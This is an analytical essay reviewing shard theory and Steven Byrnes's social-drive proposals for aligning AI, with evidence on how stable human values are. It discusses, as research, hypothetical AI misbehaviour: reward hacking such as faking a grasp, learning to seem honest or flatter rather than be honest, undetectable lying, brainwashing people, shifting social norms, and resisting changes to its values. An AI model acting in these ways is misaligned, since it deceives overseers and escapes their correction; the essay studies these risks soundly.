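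He also expects that the robot's "diamond" value would be about something close to diamonds, perhaps glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than diamonds existing. Turner asks why these values would replace the intended one rather than form alongside it. He agrees that failing to form the right shard is one of the main ways the story could go wrong, but he expects fairly simple measures to prevent it and calls it a research question rather than a fatal flaw.

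John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, points out in a comment on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* that the training rewards the robot for being near diamonds but not for making them. The robot may therefore never consider creating any, and it could even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. Wentworth suggests rewarding it for increasing the amount of diamond in its environment. The simplicity of this fix partly supports Turner, but the fix depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and the corresponding mistake about people would be harder to spot. An assistant rewarded when its users are pleased might come to care about their wellbeing or about being around pleased users, and its behavior can look the same either way for years.

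Commenters on Soares's essay disagree about what the comparison with evolution shows. One points out that people have many separate drives, such as wanting sex and wanting their children to be safe, rather than a single wish to spread their genes, and that most people still have children. Another replies that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and that contraception lets people satisfy these drives without having children. If each generation is smaller than the last, there are eventually no descendants. The drives matched reproduction well in the conditions that produced them, but less well once technology gave people new options. A slightly wrong value in a powerful AI could fail in the same way, although developers, unlike evolution, can look for such mismatches in advance.

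### What mislabelled rewards would do

Wentworth regards a different problem as fatal, which is that trainers make mistakes. If they sometimes reward the robot for approaching a fake diamond that fools them, "what the trainers take for a diamond" matches the rewards better than "diamond" does, and a shard built around it should end up stronger than one built around real diamonds. He thinks people might just about manage to label diamonds without errors, but will obviously mislabel some examples of good behaviour.

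Pope answers that learners rarely work out what lies behind their rewards. People discovered the brain's reward circuitry by studying neuroscience, not by noticing what felt good. Artificial networks also tend to memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead of finding a more complicated rule that covers them. Pope expects the robot to have many shards based on slightly different concepts of a diamond, so it might prefer polished, well-cut stones to a raw slab, as its trainers probably would.

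Wentworth partly accepts this, but he says the robot only has to pick up simple patterns in the errors, not understand the whole labelling process. He recalls an experiment in which an AI learned to hold a robotic grabber in front of a ball so that it appeared to have grasped it. He also expects a shard's strength to grow exponentially with how well it predicts the labels, so a few errors could have a large effect.

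The size of the problem depends on that last claim. Suppose the robot earns 100 rewards, ten of them for approaching fakes. If every reward adds the same amount, the shard for apparent diamonds gets 100 units and the shard for real ones gets 90. This small gap fits Turner's view that the strength of the intended value falls smoothly as the trainers make more mistakes. But if each correctly predicted label doubles a shard's strength, the ten extra rewards make the shard for apparent diamonds about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as strong as the shard for real ones.

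My toy agent adds a similar amount for each feature present, as in the first case. Large networks are probably somewhere in between. An influence that passes through several layers depends on a product of weights, and when some of those weights are already large, the updates to the others are larger too, so an early lead tends to grow. That could help the wrong shard, but it could equally help the right one if careful early training has put it ahead, which is what Turner's story depends on.

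A commenter there doubts that what a very large network learns first keeps its advantage. The commenter argues that each update changes such a network only slightly, so it may retain every workable hypothesis, much as an ideal statistician would. The commenter also finds it too good to be true that the order of training is exactly the tool alignment needs. Turner answers that convenience doesn't make a claim false. He adds that an agent doesn't automatically find whatever would score highest. Training can only reinforce what the agent has done, so it can't reinforce an exploit the agent never tries.

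### Choices nobody knows how to make

Charlie Steiner argues in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023) that the plan doesn't specify its most important settings. Developers have to choose a series of tasks and a reward signal, and different choices produce different shards. If the tasks are too simple, an AI can do well with habits that have nothing to do with people, and if they get hard too quickly, it may learn a bad substitute for what the developers intended. Similarly, someone taught chess by playing a far stronger program and being rewarded for each piece they took would learn to trade pieces rather than to win.

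Developers face more choices when the goal is human values. They must decide whether the AI should learn to be good to individuals or to groups, over what period, and how to reward it in moral dilemmas, or whether to leave dilemmas out. They also have to time when the AI becomes able to protect its values. If this happens too early, the AI may keep crude values, and if it happens too late, the AI may already have learned to exploit the reward. Steiner asks how anyone would know that a given set of answers was good enough, though he doesn't think there has to be a single best set.

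Turner replies that value formation may be robust enough for the obvious set-ups to work, and that this could be true even if nobody knows it yet. Another reader, who favours shard theory, thinks almost any friendly values would be enough to prevent catastrophe and that developers can fix the details as they go. Steiner answers that robustness always means robustness to some range of choices, and people who don't understand the problem will choose from a wide range. If a plan needs ten independent choices to be acceptable and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten are acceptable is only about 11%. Mistakes that developers can notice and undo would do much less harm, so Steiner's objection is strongest for choices they can make only once, such as when the AI becomes able to resist changes.

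As a commenter on Turner's story pointed out, shard theory also explains little about how shards develop from simple reflexes into something like agents with beliefs and desires that negotiate with each other. Turner replied that the gap was smaller than the commenter claimed but still "substantial", and that he was trying to write out in code what planning with shards might look like.

The gap matters because a reflex doesn't determine what a planner built on it will want. Suppose training gives an AI the habit of comforting people who are sad. As it learns to plan, the habit could become a wish for people to have better lives, a wish not to see sad people, or a policy of keeping bad news from people. All three fit the original habit. Later training can rule some of them out, just as Turner's gambles favour wanting more diamonds, but only if the developers think to include cases where the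 three lead to different actions.

I think the second premise holds in a limited form. Reward doesn't produce values at random, and well-chosen contrasts can guide quite well which values it produces. The imprecision comes from distinctions that training never tests, and human values involve a great many of these.

### Predicting a value from its training

Udell's *Shard Theory* claims that shard theory makes several predictions about people and artificial agents. The most useful prediction for a developer would be which values a particular training schedule will produce. Explaining afterwards why an agent came to like diamonds doesn't show that anyone could have chosen that result.

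In a proper test, researchers would use the network, the tasks and the rewards to make a forecast, and write it down before training began. The forecast would have to cover choices where the candidate values conflict, such as whether the robot will stay beside one diamond or leave it to make ten somewhere else, and whether it will prefer a dull raw diamond to a glittering fake. It should give probabilities and beat a simple guess, such as that the agent will do whatever would have scored highest in training. It should also hold for training schedules that researchers didn't use to work out their theory.

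Steiner wanted people to start on this with video games and simulated bodies, and Turner said he had already proposed much the same work. Turner has some reason to expect the results to carry over to larger systems, because Pope had pointed him to a study in which image-recognition networks learned the same examples in a similar order even when their designs differed. But the researchers also constructed artificial data for which this wasn't true, and learning to recognise things in the same order is different from acquiring the same values.

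A commenter on Soares's essay imagines training a million agents with slightly different rewards, seeing which come closest to valuing diamonds, and using the results to plan the next million. The commenter acknowledges that the agents that seem best may just be better liars, so researchers would need to check the values inside the network as well as the behaviour.

Turner's diamond story is a proposal, and the only evidence from trained agents he offers in it is "weak-moderate" and consists of videos of agents that had learned the wrong goal. He later found signs of several context-dependent shards in a maze-solving network. This supports the claim that shards exist, but predicting which shards a new training schedule will produce is harder than finding them in a trained network. In their 2023 exchange, Turner agreed with Steiner that people would need more information before they could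 be highly confident in alignment by this route. Steiner said he would be surprised if current experiments could predict when an agent will start acting to preserve its own goals.

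## Values built from social instincts

In Turner's diamond story, the trainers use a simple reward and focus mainly on choosing the training situations, whereas Steven Byrnes focuses mainly on the reward function. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he asks why people don't always pursue their goals ruthlessly, and he lists shard theory among the explanations he finds wrong, vague or otherwise unsatisfying. His own explanation is that people have innate drives that reward them when others are happy and when others think well of them. An AI without such drives would not develop the values that come from them, however carefully its developers chose its experiences.

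### How a drive becomes a value

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). A large learning system, which includes the cortex, starts from random settings and learns within a person's lifetime. A small innate system, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by genes. It contains the innate drives and supplies the reward.

The learning system also acquires an estimate of how good each thought or plan is. It needs one because rewards often arrive long after the decisions that led to them. A standard way to train such an estimate uses the temporal-difference error:

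δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the learner's current estimate of the value of a situation or thought *s*, r is the reward that arrives next, and V(s′) is the estimate for whatever follows. The discount γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. The error is the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, minus the value the learner had expected. The learner raises V(s) if things go better than expected, which makes the error positive, and lowers it if they go worse.

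Suppose a girl thinks of a joke, tells it, and her friend laughs, which gives her a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let her correct half of each error. The first time, the value of telling the joke rises from 0 to 0.5, while the value of thinking of one stays at 0. The next time, thinking of a joke leads to telling it, which is now worth 0.5, so the error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the value of thinking of one rises to about 0.23. After many laughs, telling a joke is worth 1 and thinking of one is worth 0.9. But if her friend stops laughing, both values fall.

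In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a learned value persists only if it matches a lasting pattern in the reward function, because a brain never stops learning. Innate drives could therefore keep restoring the values that grow from them, but they could also gradually weaken a value that developers had installed in some other way.

The estimate can still override the reward for a while, because it determines which plan a person follows before any reward arrives. In Byrnes's example, a person refuses an addictive drug because the plan to take it looks bad, so she never experiences how rewarding it would be. An opioid addict may even take naltrexone, a medicine that blocks the high, to bring his rewards in line with his values. An AI that changed its own rewards this way would alarm its developers.

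Byrnes also thinks that a thought alone can trigger a reward in humans. You might puzzle for an hour over something an important person said, then realise it was a compliment and feel pleased, although nothing around you has changed. He uses the example of a big spider to explain why brains might work this way. If only the sight of the spider felt bad, you could stop the bad feeling by closing your eyes, even though the spider was still there. He proposes that learned predictors extend the innate reaction from seeing a spider to believing that one is nearby. In the same way, someone can feel bad about a friend's grief when the friend is in another country.

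The evidence for this is uneven. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes says rodent studies have clearly established that groups of neurons, especially in the hypothalamus, can produce innate social reactions. He expects similar small circuits to underlie the human wish to be liked, but nobody has identified them. In the comments under *Social drives 2* (2025), he says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet found the neurons he thinks mark someone as a friend or an enemy.

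### Why a loving family isn't enough

A child responds to kindness by becoming kind because something in the child makes that response possible. Programmers would have to build the equivalent into an AI before raising it in a loving family could make it kind. Byrnes notes that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way, and that the stories often end with somebody losing a limb. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues that an AI that only wants paperclips would still want paperclips after being raised by loving parents.

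Upbringing matters once the drives are there. People who grow up in different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect in childhood can do terrible harm. Byrnes thinks a loving family would probably work for an AI that had the right drives, but he doubts it's necessary or practical. If an AI could live through 20 years of experience in a week, thousands of hours of conversation at human speed would take up most of its training time, and a company that insisted on them would fall behind its competitors. He suggests the AI could learn a good deal from sped-up videos.

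All of this applies to the social-instinct path. By 2026 Byrnes was much more pessimistic about the controlled path, where developers would choose the AI's goals directly. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he has ideas for making an AI want something simple, concrete or easy to check, or something related to people's feelings. But he doesn't know how to make it want something as complicated as what people would want if they knew more.

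### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes sorts the main human social rewards by whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | Friend | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Not thinking about me | Sympathy Reward: I feel good when they feel good | Schadenfreude Reward: I feel good when they suffer |
| Thinking about me | Approval Reward: I feel good when they feel good about me | Provocation Reward: I enjoy picking a fight |

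He would leave the two enemy rewards out of an AI, since it could stand up to a bully out of concern for the victims, without spite. But he worries that an AI lacking a major human emotion might be worse at empathizing with people who have it. A commenter on the *Notes* suspects that the process that makes allies also makes enemies, so a capable system would tend to develop both.

Sympathy Reward starts with something like a child's pleasure at seeing her friend happy. Through the learning described above, she comes to value her friend's happiness, and then the plans that make it more likely. Byrnes thinks the same reward later affects her moral reasoning. The principle that nobody should suffer appeals to her partly because sympathy has made similar thoughts rewarding.

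Sympathy alone, though, concerns how people feel, not what they want. Byrnes says it gives us some motivation to put an unhappy man into a machine that simulates a perfect life, whether or not he agrees, or to slip a magical antidepressant into his drink. Most people would refuse to do either, but a powerful AI driven only by sympathy might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace humanity with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

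The resistance comes from Approval Reward, which makes a person enjoy praise, dread blame and pick up the norms of people she admires. Byrnes notes, for example, that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Thoughts alone can trigger the reward, so she also enjoys imagining how she would look to the people she admires. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, and he identifies this small, private reward with pride.

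Pride can make a person side with some of her own desires against others. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, she will think of the walks as what she really wants and the reading as an addiction. She would think the opposite if her friends were bookish. Similarly, a person who admires honesty and respect for others' wishes in other people can come to value those traits for their own sake. She will then object to drugging someone's drink even if it would make him happy.

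Other researchers treat pride and approval as rewards. Estrada's *The Purpose of Pride* reports on a 2018 study whose lead author, the psychologist Daniel Sznycer, describes pride as an internal reward that draws people towards acts others will value. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and that norms began to spread this way. Both claims could be true even if Byrnes's circuit doesn't exist. Neither gives a reason to expect the norms to be good, and Byrnes agrees that people can learn to care about almost anything, including baggy jeans, through approval.

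Byrnes thinks an ordinary reward for good behaviour wouldn't have the same effect. If a trainer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, he expects the robot would come to want people to notice it following rules. A lie that fooled the trainer would bring the robot as much reward as the truth. Human approval is different because part of the reward depends on a person's own thoughts, which she can't hide from the reward system.

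To copy this, developers would need an AI whose reward function could pick out its thoughts about human feelings. They might give it emotions like ours, or find and label the concepts its network uses to predict people's emotions. Byrnes leans towards the second option but says nobody has a full model of human emotions to guide the work. The AI could learn sympathy from watching videos, but it would need live conversation to learn approval, because the people in a video aren't thinking about the AI.

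### Two routes to pride in honesty

Approval can lead an AI to take pride in honesty, but it can also lead it to flatter people. Byrnes therefore asks what determines the virtues an AI takes pride in. He describes two routes, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it and enjoys their good opinion. On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine, then comes to admire other people who love it and feels proud to be like them.

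Suppose developers try the person-first route and build an AI that wants the approval of a good man called Hugh. They can't easily choose which of his opinions the AI picks up. Hugh will approve of honest actions, but also of a few that only look honest. "Get Hugh's approval" therefore fits the AI's rewards better than "be honest" does, just as "what the trainers take for a diamond" fits the rewards better than "diamond" in John Wentworth's objection to shard theory. Byrnes adds that seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest, because how the AI comes across helps to predict what Hugh does next.

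Byrnes prefers the desire-first route, which would start from an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. An AI with those feelings might come to admire people who think and speak clearly, and then take pride in doing so itself. He thinks this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty and so keen to explain things he believes he has worked out. Compassion might develop similarly. Everyone learns that compassionate people are good to have around, so people come to admire compassion and take pride in being compassionate themselves.

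The argument is weakest in the step from enjoying the truth to telling it. A spy, for example, can hate being confused and still lie for a living. As Byrnes says, any capable agent will want accurate beliefs because they help it get other things. An AI could therefore love understanding and still be happy to leave people uninformed. To connect the two, he relies on some "cross-talk" between a person's own excitement and her thoughts about other people's feelings. An earlier version of his idea depended on a mistaken belief that others share one's interests, which a clever AI would soon correct. He now leans towards a mechanism that doesn't need a false belief and would be more likely to last as an AI becomes more intelligent, but he hasn't settled the details. Most of the support for this route comes from his reflections on his own temperament and his impression that many people who do good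 work on AI safety are similar.

### Three ways it could go wrong

Even a well-built sympathy drive is no use if the AI doesn't apply it to people. The AI might be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks humans have innate detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, which reliably pick out family members but leave room for disagreement about whether flies deserve sympathy. For an AI, he proposes using ordinary machine learning to detect human faces and speech. He would tune its concern to people specifically and let animals benefit because people care about them.

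That would help the AI notice people, but noticing someone in pain doesn't always lead to helping. Sympathy makes another person's pain unpleasant, and people can escape that feeling by looking away, or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, doesn't matter or is fine. Byrnes says the real puzzle is why anyone ever keeps looking. Part of his answer is that people like to think of themselves as compassionate, which is again Approval Reward. Detectors for faces and voices would also be little help in recognizing a human brain copied into software, which may have neither a face nor a voice.

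The AI also has to care what people think of it. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay objects that it might not, just as people don't care whether birds approve of what they eat. Byrnes replies that programmers could adjust settings that affect this, including some with no equivalent in the brain, and that nobody can judge the danger without a much more detailed plan.

His next worry is that decent behaviour may depend on the risk of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. An AI much cleverer than the people around it could think of lies that nobody would detect. If all it wanted was admiration, it could also brainwash people into admiring it. The learning rule above shows how the feeling that discourages lying might fade. Suppose the thought of telling a lie starts with a value of −1, and each lie with no bad result corrects a tenth of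 the error. After 22 such lies, the value is about −0.1.

Byrnes argues both sides of this in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist says that pride doesn't need a real audience, because people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. The optimist also argues that Byrnes's fear of being caught in a lie comes from his pride in being honest and correct. Byrnes would hate being caught even if the other person didn't mind, yet he happily disagrees in public with people who will think less of him for it. The pessimist replies that people start behaving badly or strangely when they have no social contact or too much power, so pride may need occasional real approval and shame to sustain it. The optimist counters that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for about 30 years.

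One leader is weak evidence, especially since the optimist grants that the leader's power wasn't absolute. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they form in the right way, and he suggests the desire-first route as a way to do that. Whether the dread in the example would fade also depends on whether the innate reaction to the thought of lying keeps changing through learning too, and Byrnes is undecided about whether it should.

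The third danger is that the AI's desire for an outcome gradually defeats its virtues. Imagine an AI that wants to maximize pleasure in the world but also to respect social norms. Without ever breaking a norm, it might shift the norms year by year until people accept the heroin drips. Byrnes's pessimist thinks virtues are too "squishy" to prevent this, especially if they depend on human opinions that the AI can influence.

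The optimist answers that an AI's virtues needn't be short-sighted. If it cares about what sort of force it is in the world, it can notice that it is slowly changing people's judgement and decide to stop. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, while a single powerful AI could plan ahead. The pessimist says this only shows that the virtues might win. The AI still has to trade the present against the future, and the optimist hasn't shown how much weight each will get. Byrnes ends up thinking that the problem isn't hopeless in principle, but that the plan could easily fail in practice if the balance is wrong.

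### Is there a right amount of sympathy?

The optimist also argues more generally that there should be a range of strengths for Sympathy Reward where sympathy does something important without overriding everything else. This range would lie between an extremely strong reward, which makes the AI force pleasure on everyone, and an extremely weak one, which does nothing. Even the pessimist more or less accepts this argument, though he says it isn't airtight.

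A small example shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the two extremes. Suppose an AI can ignore a man, help him on his own terms, or force pleasure on him. Ignoring him gives him no pleasure, helping gives him 1 unit, and forcing gives him 10. Helping takes the AI 1 unit of effort, and forcing lowers its pride by *d* units. If *s* is the strength of its sympathy, the three options score 0, *s* − 1 and 10*s* − *d*, and the AI picks the highest.

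If *d* is 20, the optimist is right. The AI ignores the man when *s* is below 1, helps him when it is between 1 and about 2.1, and forces pleasure on him above that. If *d* is 8, the AI still ignores him when *s* is low and forces pleasure on him when *s* is high, but it switches directly from one to the other at 0.8, so no strength of sympathy makes it help. In this example, a good range exists only if *d* is above 10, meaning the AI minds forcing people more than ten times as much as it minds the effort of helping them.

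A setting that makes the AI behave well can also stop working when the AI gains new abilities. With *d* = 20 and *s* = 1.5, the AI helps. Suppose it then invents a technology that raises the pleasure it can force on someone from 10 units to 100. Forcing now scores 150 − 20 = 130, while helping still scores 0.5, so the AI switches to forcing. Its drives haven't changed, and every test before the invention would have shown it behaving well.

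Byrnes could reply that pride deters people more strongly from worse acts. Someone who would be ashamed to drug one person's drink would presumably be far more ashamed to drug a whole city's. If this deterrent grows at least as fast as the temptation, or if some acts are out of the question, the good range can survive new technology. But that depends on how pride works, which the argument from extremes doesn't address.

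Ordinary people are better evidence that a workable balance exists, since they have sympathy and don't force strangers into pleasure machines, although they also lack the power to do it to everyone. Developers would still have to find that balance for an AI. Byrnes says he wouldn't know where to begin guessing the right strengths without trial and error, and that any test will differ from the real world in ways that matter. An AI might, for instance, feel compassion for other AIs and none for humans.

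### What Byrnes expects

Byrnes writes in the *Notes* that he hates his favourite plan, the truth-seeking adviser, and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse. He assumes that one group already has a ruthless brain-like AGI, that others are probably a year or two behind at most, and that attempts to stop the technology have failed. He expects failure partly because people might not believe the adviser, even if it had good values and gave the right advice.

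Byrnes is more hopeful about whether the values would last, but he says less about it. An AI that can rewrite itself could undo its developers' choices. In a footnote in the *Notes*, Byrnes says he thinks all the plans he proposes there would be reflectively stable if they worked at all, but that he may be missing something and hasn't thought about it very carefully.

His 2025 essay on human intuitions gives a reason for doubt. People want to keep most of their goals, as a parent wants to keep loving her children, but he argues that pride mostly doesn't work this way. If the people you admire would be impressed by someone whose desires change over time, you will probably be glad when yours do. He notes some exceptions. Someone who wants to impress a real person in the future will want to keep that goal, and a person's values affect whom she admires, which makes those values slightly harder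 to change. Even so, he expects that an AI with Approval Reward would change on reflection at least as much as people do, and perhaps more, because it would have more ways to modify itself.

The two positions are compatible if the AI keeps its drives and a few central values while the rest change. Byrnes suggests something like this when he says we can trust the AI to use foresight to preserve the values important to it. But pride in honesty would then have to be one of those values, and the drive that produced it wouldn't guarantee that it was.

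## How steady human values are

Both approaches rest on the fact that people already learn to care about one another. Quintin Pope told Filan that anyone who wants an AI to match human values should know how those values arise and how they change. The argument from the human case has three premises:

1. People get their values from fairly crude rewards, such as sweetness, pain and the pleasure of being liked.
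2. Many of them end up caring about others.
3. That care lasts.

Therefore a similar process could give an AI a lasting care for people.

### What people say they value

Most of the data on the second and third premises come from questionnaires based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He arranges ten basic values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. Benevolence (care for the people one knows) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature) lie opposite power and achievement.

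In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (2022), Leijen, van Herk and Bardi followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Benevolence ranked highest overall, which supports the second premise. But the survey measured it with items such as "helpful" and "true friendship", which mostly concern people close to the respondent. Universalism, measured with items such as equality and a world at peace, came fifth of the nine values in the first survey, just behind pleasure and a comfortable life. A powerful AI would deal mainly with strangers, so universalism is closer to what it would need. People may also rate a value highly without acting on it.

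The usual measure of persistence is a rank-order correlation. If everyone keeps the same place in the ranking from most to least benevolent, it is 1, and if the first survey doesn't help to predict the second, it is 0. The average across the nine values was 0.53 over the first year and 0.44 over the 12 years. Few people change their values enough in a year to explain a figure as low as 0.53, so much of the shortfall from 1 must be noise in the answers. If all of the first year's shortfall was noise, the corrected figure for 12 years is 0.44/0.53, or about 0.83. Some of that shortfall was probably real change, so the true figure is likely lower.

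Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ordering of the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but for the youngest generation, born from 1980 to 1992, it was 0.51. A quarter of the whole sample had correlations below 0.47, and the lowest was −0.97, an almost complete reversal. Careless answers could explain some of the extreme cases, but someone about to give great power to a single agent has to worry about those cases as well as the median.

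These correlations can't show whether people become kinder or crueller on average, because they stay the same if everyone changes by the same amount. In the Dutch data, the average change was mostly towards caring. Universalism rose in every generation except the oldest, benevolence rose slightly in the youngest, and the importance of power fell, especially among the young.

People who care about others may also be more willing to keep answering surveys for 12 years. Partly for this reason, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, studied the same panel but included people who had dropped out or joined late. Among 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70, they too found that universalism became more important throughout adult life. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German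 panels, one covering 26 years, and found that values kept changing in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth. The change was again towards concern for others.

Panel studies have produced mixed results. In a three-year New Zealand study that Smallenbroek and Stanciu summarise, older people cared more about others than younger people did, yet individuals came to care slightly less over time. Comparing age groups can therefore mislead us about how individuals change. Similarly, *Human Values Across the Lifespan* reports that older people value pleasure less than younger ones, but Leijen and colleagues found no such decline within individuals and found instead that the generations differed from the start.

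### Does caring more make the care last?

If strongly held values were the most stable, developers could protect an AI's kindness by making it strong. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, tested that premise in people by surveying 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. They estimated how closely the two sets of answers matched for people who cared little about a value, people who cared a lot, and those in between.

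| Value | Low importance (20th percentile) | Middle | High importance (80th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over resources | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Tradition | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Universal concern | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Caring for people close by | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Most values were much more stable among people who considered them more important. Someone who put great weight on wealth in 2017 very probably still did in 2019. But the people who valued caring most were no more consistent about it than those who valued it least.

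Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms press everyone to act kindly, whatever their own values, so acting kindly strengthens a person's sense of the norm more than the value itself. They didn't test this possible explanation. If it is right, people stay kind partly because others around them expect it, and an AI that no longer depended on anyone's good opinion would lack that support.

Conflict among a person's values also predicts that those values will change. *Value incoherence precedes value change* combines 13 samples totaling 7,126 children and adolescents. Those who held unusual combinations of values, such as prizing both obedience and independence, later changed their values more. A mind made of many separately learned shards could start with many such conflicts, although the study covers only young people.

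### Genes, homes and luck

Psychologists have challenged the first premise too. In *The heritability of human values*, Geoffrey Miller (2022) objects that shard theory comes close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate, with a few simple built-in rewards and everything else learned. He cites evidence that genes influence moral, religious and political values, and estimates that they account for about 40% of the differences in political values.

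Such figures come largely from comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* gives correlations for cooperativeness, a trait related to benevolence, of 0.59 between identical twins and 0.40 between fraternal ones. If both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings and the effects of genes simply add up, then the differences between people divide as follows:

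- genes: 2 × (0.59 − 0.40) = 0.38
- surroundings the twins share: 0.59 − 0.38 = 0.21
- everything else: 1 − 0.59 = 0.41

"Everything else" means whatever makes identical twins differ, including measurement error, as *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* notes. The genetic share is also uncertain. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* warns that culture passed from parents to children can look just like genetics unless researchers have special data, such as data on adopted children.

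The overall pattern still supports Miller. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all published twin studies of values and found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values. Kandler (2016) studied 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents, and found that shared genes explained most of the resemblance between parents and children. The largest source of differences was experience that family members don't share. Upbringing matters more for some attitudes than others. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* reports that parents influence how authoritarian their children become, but hardly affect how much the children favour hierarchy between groups.

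In the comments under Miller's essay, Pope guesses that genes explain about half of the differences between people in any trait, including values. He sees no conflict with shard theory, which is about how genes influence values. Steven Byrnes describes one way they could do so, through the reward function. Suppose Alice is born with rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she doesn't hear any until she is an adult, when she finds that she likes them. Her opinion is partly heritable even though she wasn't born with it, and the heritability of such opinions rises with age as people find the ideas that suit them.

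Authoritarianism doesn't fit Byrnes's general idea well. In the twin-family study, differences in authoritarianism grew between adolescence and adulthood, but surroundings that twins share, not genes, accounted for the growth. Other evidence fits better. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, found that a genetic score for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, was related to the whole pattern of people's values around Schwartz's circle. We would expect this if genes affect how bad a threat feels and that feeling then shifts many values at once, but the result doesn't show that this is the cause.

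So a heritable difference in values is compatible with learning from rewards. The first premise's claim that the reward circuitry is crude is doubtful. Byrnes calls the circuitry intricate and guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. Miller adds that genes can leave out anything the environment reliably supplies, including regular patterns in how people treat one another. Even if developers copied the circuitry perfectly, an AI with a very different early life might lack experiences that human values depend on.

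Twin studies can't measure the size of that missing part, because heritability only concerns differences between people. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, and most people with fewer have had an accident, so the number of fingers is barely heritable. Similarly, genes that everyone shares could be essential to human kindness without showing up in any comparison of twins.

### When people gain power

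Most people in these panels lead fairly ordinary lives among others who can refuse them, report them or hit back. Byrnes's pessimist worries about what happens without such limits. One sceptic of the human precedent imagines a man who has held all the power in the world since birth and has learned that he can end any conflict by destroying the other side. Few people would expect him to care much about anybody.

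Psychologists can only study much smaller amounts of power. Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who had just recalled having power over someone were worse at taking another person's point of view. The Many Labs 3 project repeated one of these experiments with students at about twenty universities and did not find the effect. Asking people to remember having power may be too weak a method to show how having it affects them.

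Experiments with real money are more informative. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders decide how much they and their followers would earn. The leaders could earn more by choosing an option that shrank the group's total. Those with more followers or more options did this more often. Honest leaders did so less at first, but power affected them too. But DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people more selfish only if being moral was not an important part of how they saw themselves.

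The results are mixed, and controlling a few strangers' earnings for an hour is very different from controlling a country. Still, the results suggest that good conduct among equals is weak evidence that someone would behave well with power over others, and that whether good conduct lasts varies from person to person.

### Will people go on wanting children?

Commenters discussing Nate Soares's criticism of the diamond plan disagreed about whether people will keep having children. The answer would be evidence of whether values survive new knowledge and technology.

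Those who think the wish for children is fading can point to contraception and the smaller families of educated people. They can also point out that some couples have pets instead of babies, that religions encouraging large families have lost followers, and that some people extend their dislike of suffering into the view that nobody should be born. If women have 1.4 children on average in a population that needs 2.1 to hold steady, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, and after ten generations less than 2% of the population is left.

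Some facts also support the other side. Few people give up having children entirely for their education, and many still want children for their own sake even though they could easily avoid having them. Birth rates also vary within every country. If a tenth of the population averages 3.15 children, the rest average 1.4, and children follow their parents' example, the population falls to about 60% of its original size by the third generation but is larger than its original size by the sixth.

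That recovery is less reassuring than it looks, though. It happens because people who want large families replace those who don't, so it doesn't require anyone's wishes to last. A single powerful AI whose values went wrong would have no such rivals to replace it.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. A couple who love their two children and then use contraception have kept their own values, even though evolution selected for as many surviving descendants as possible. Human values look steady when judged by what the couple want, but they have drifted a long way from what evolution favoured. An AI's developers are in evolution's position, so they could end up with an agent that keeps its values while giving them less and less of what they trained it for.

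### From people to machines

Human values have proved fairly steady under conditions that people share but an AI might lack entirely. We have nearly the same genes and the same kind of body, we grow up among people who teach us similar norms, and hardly anyone is strong enough to ignore everyone else.

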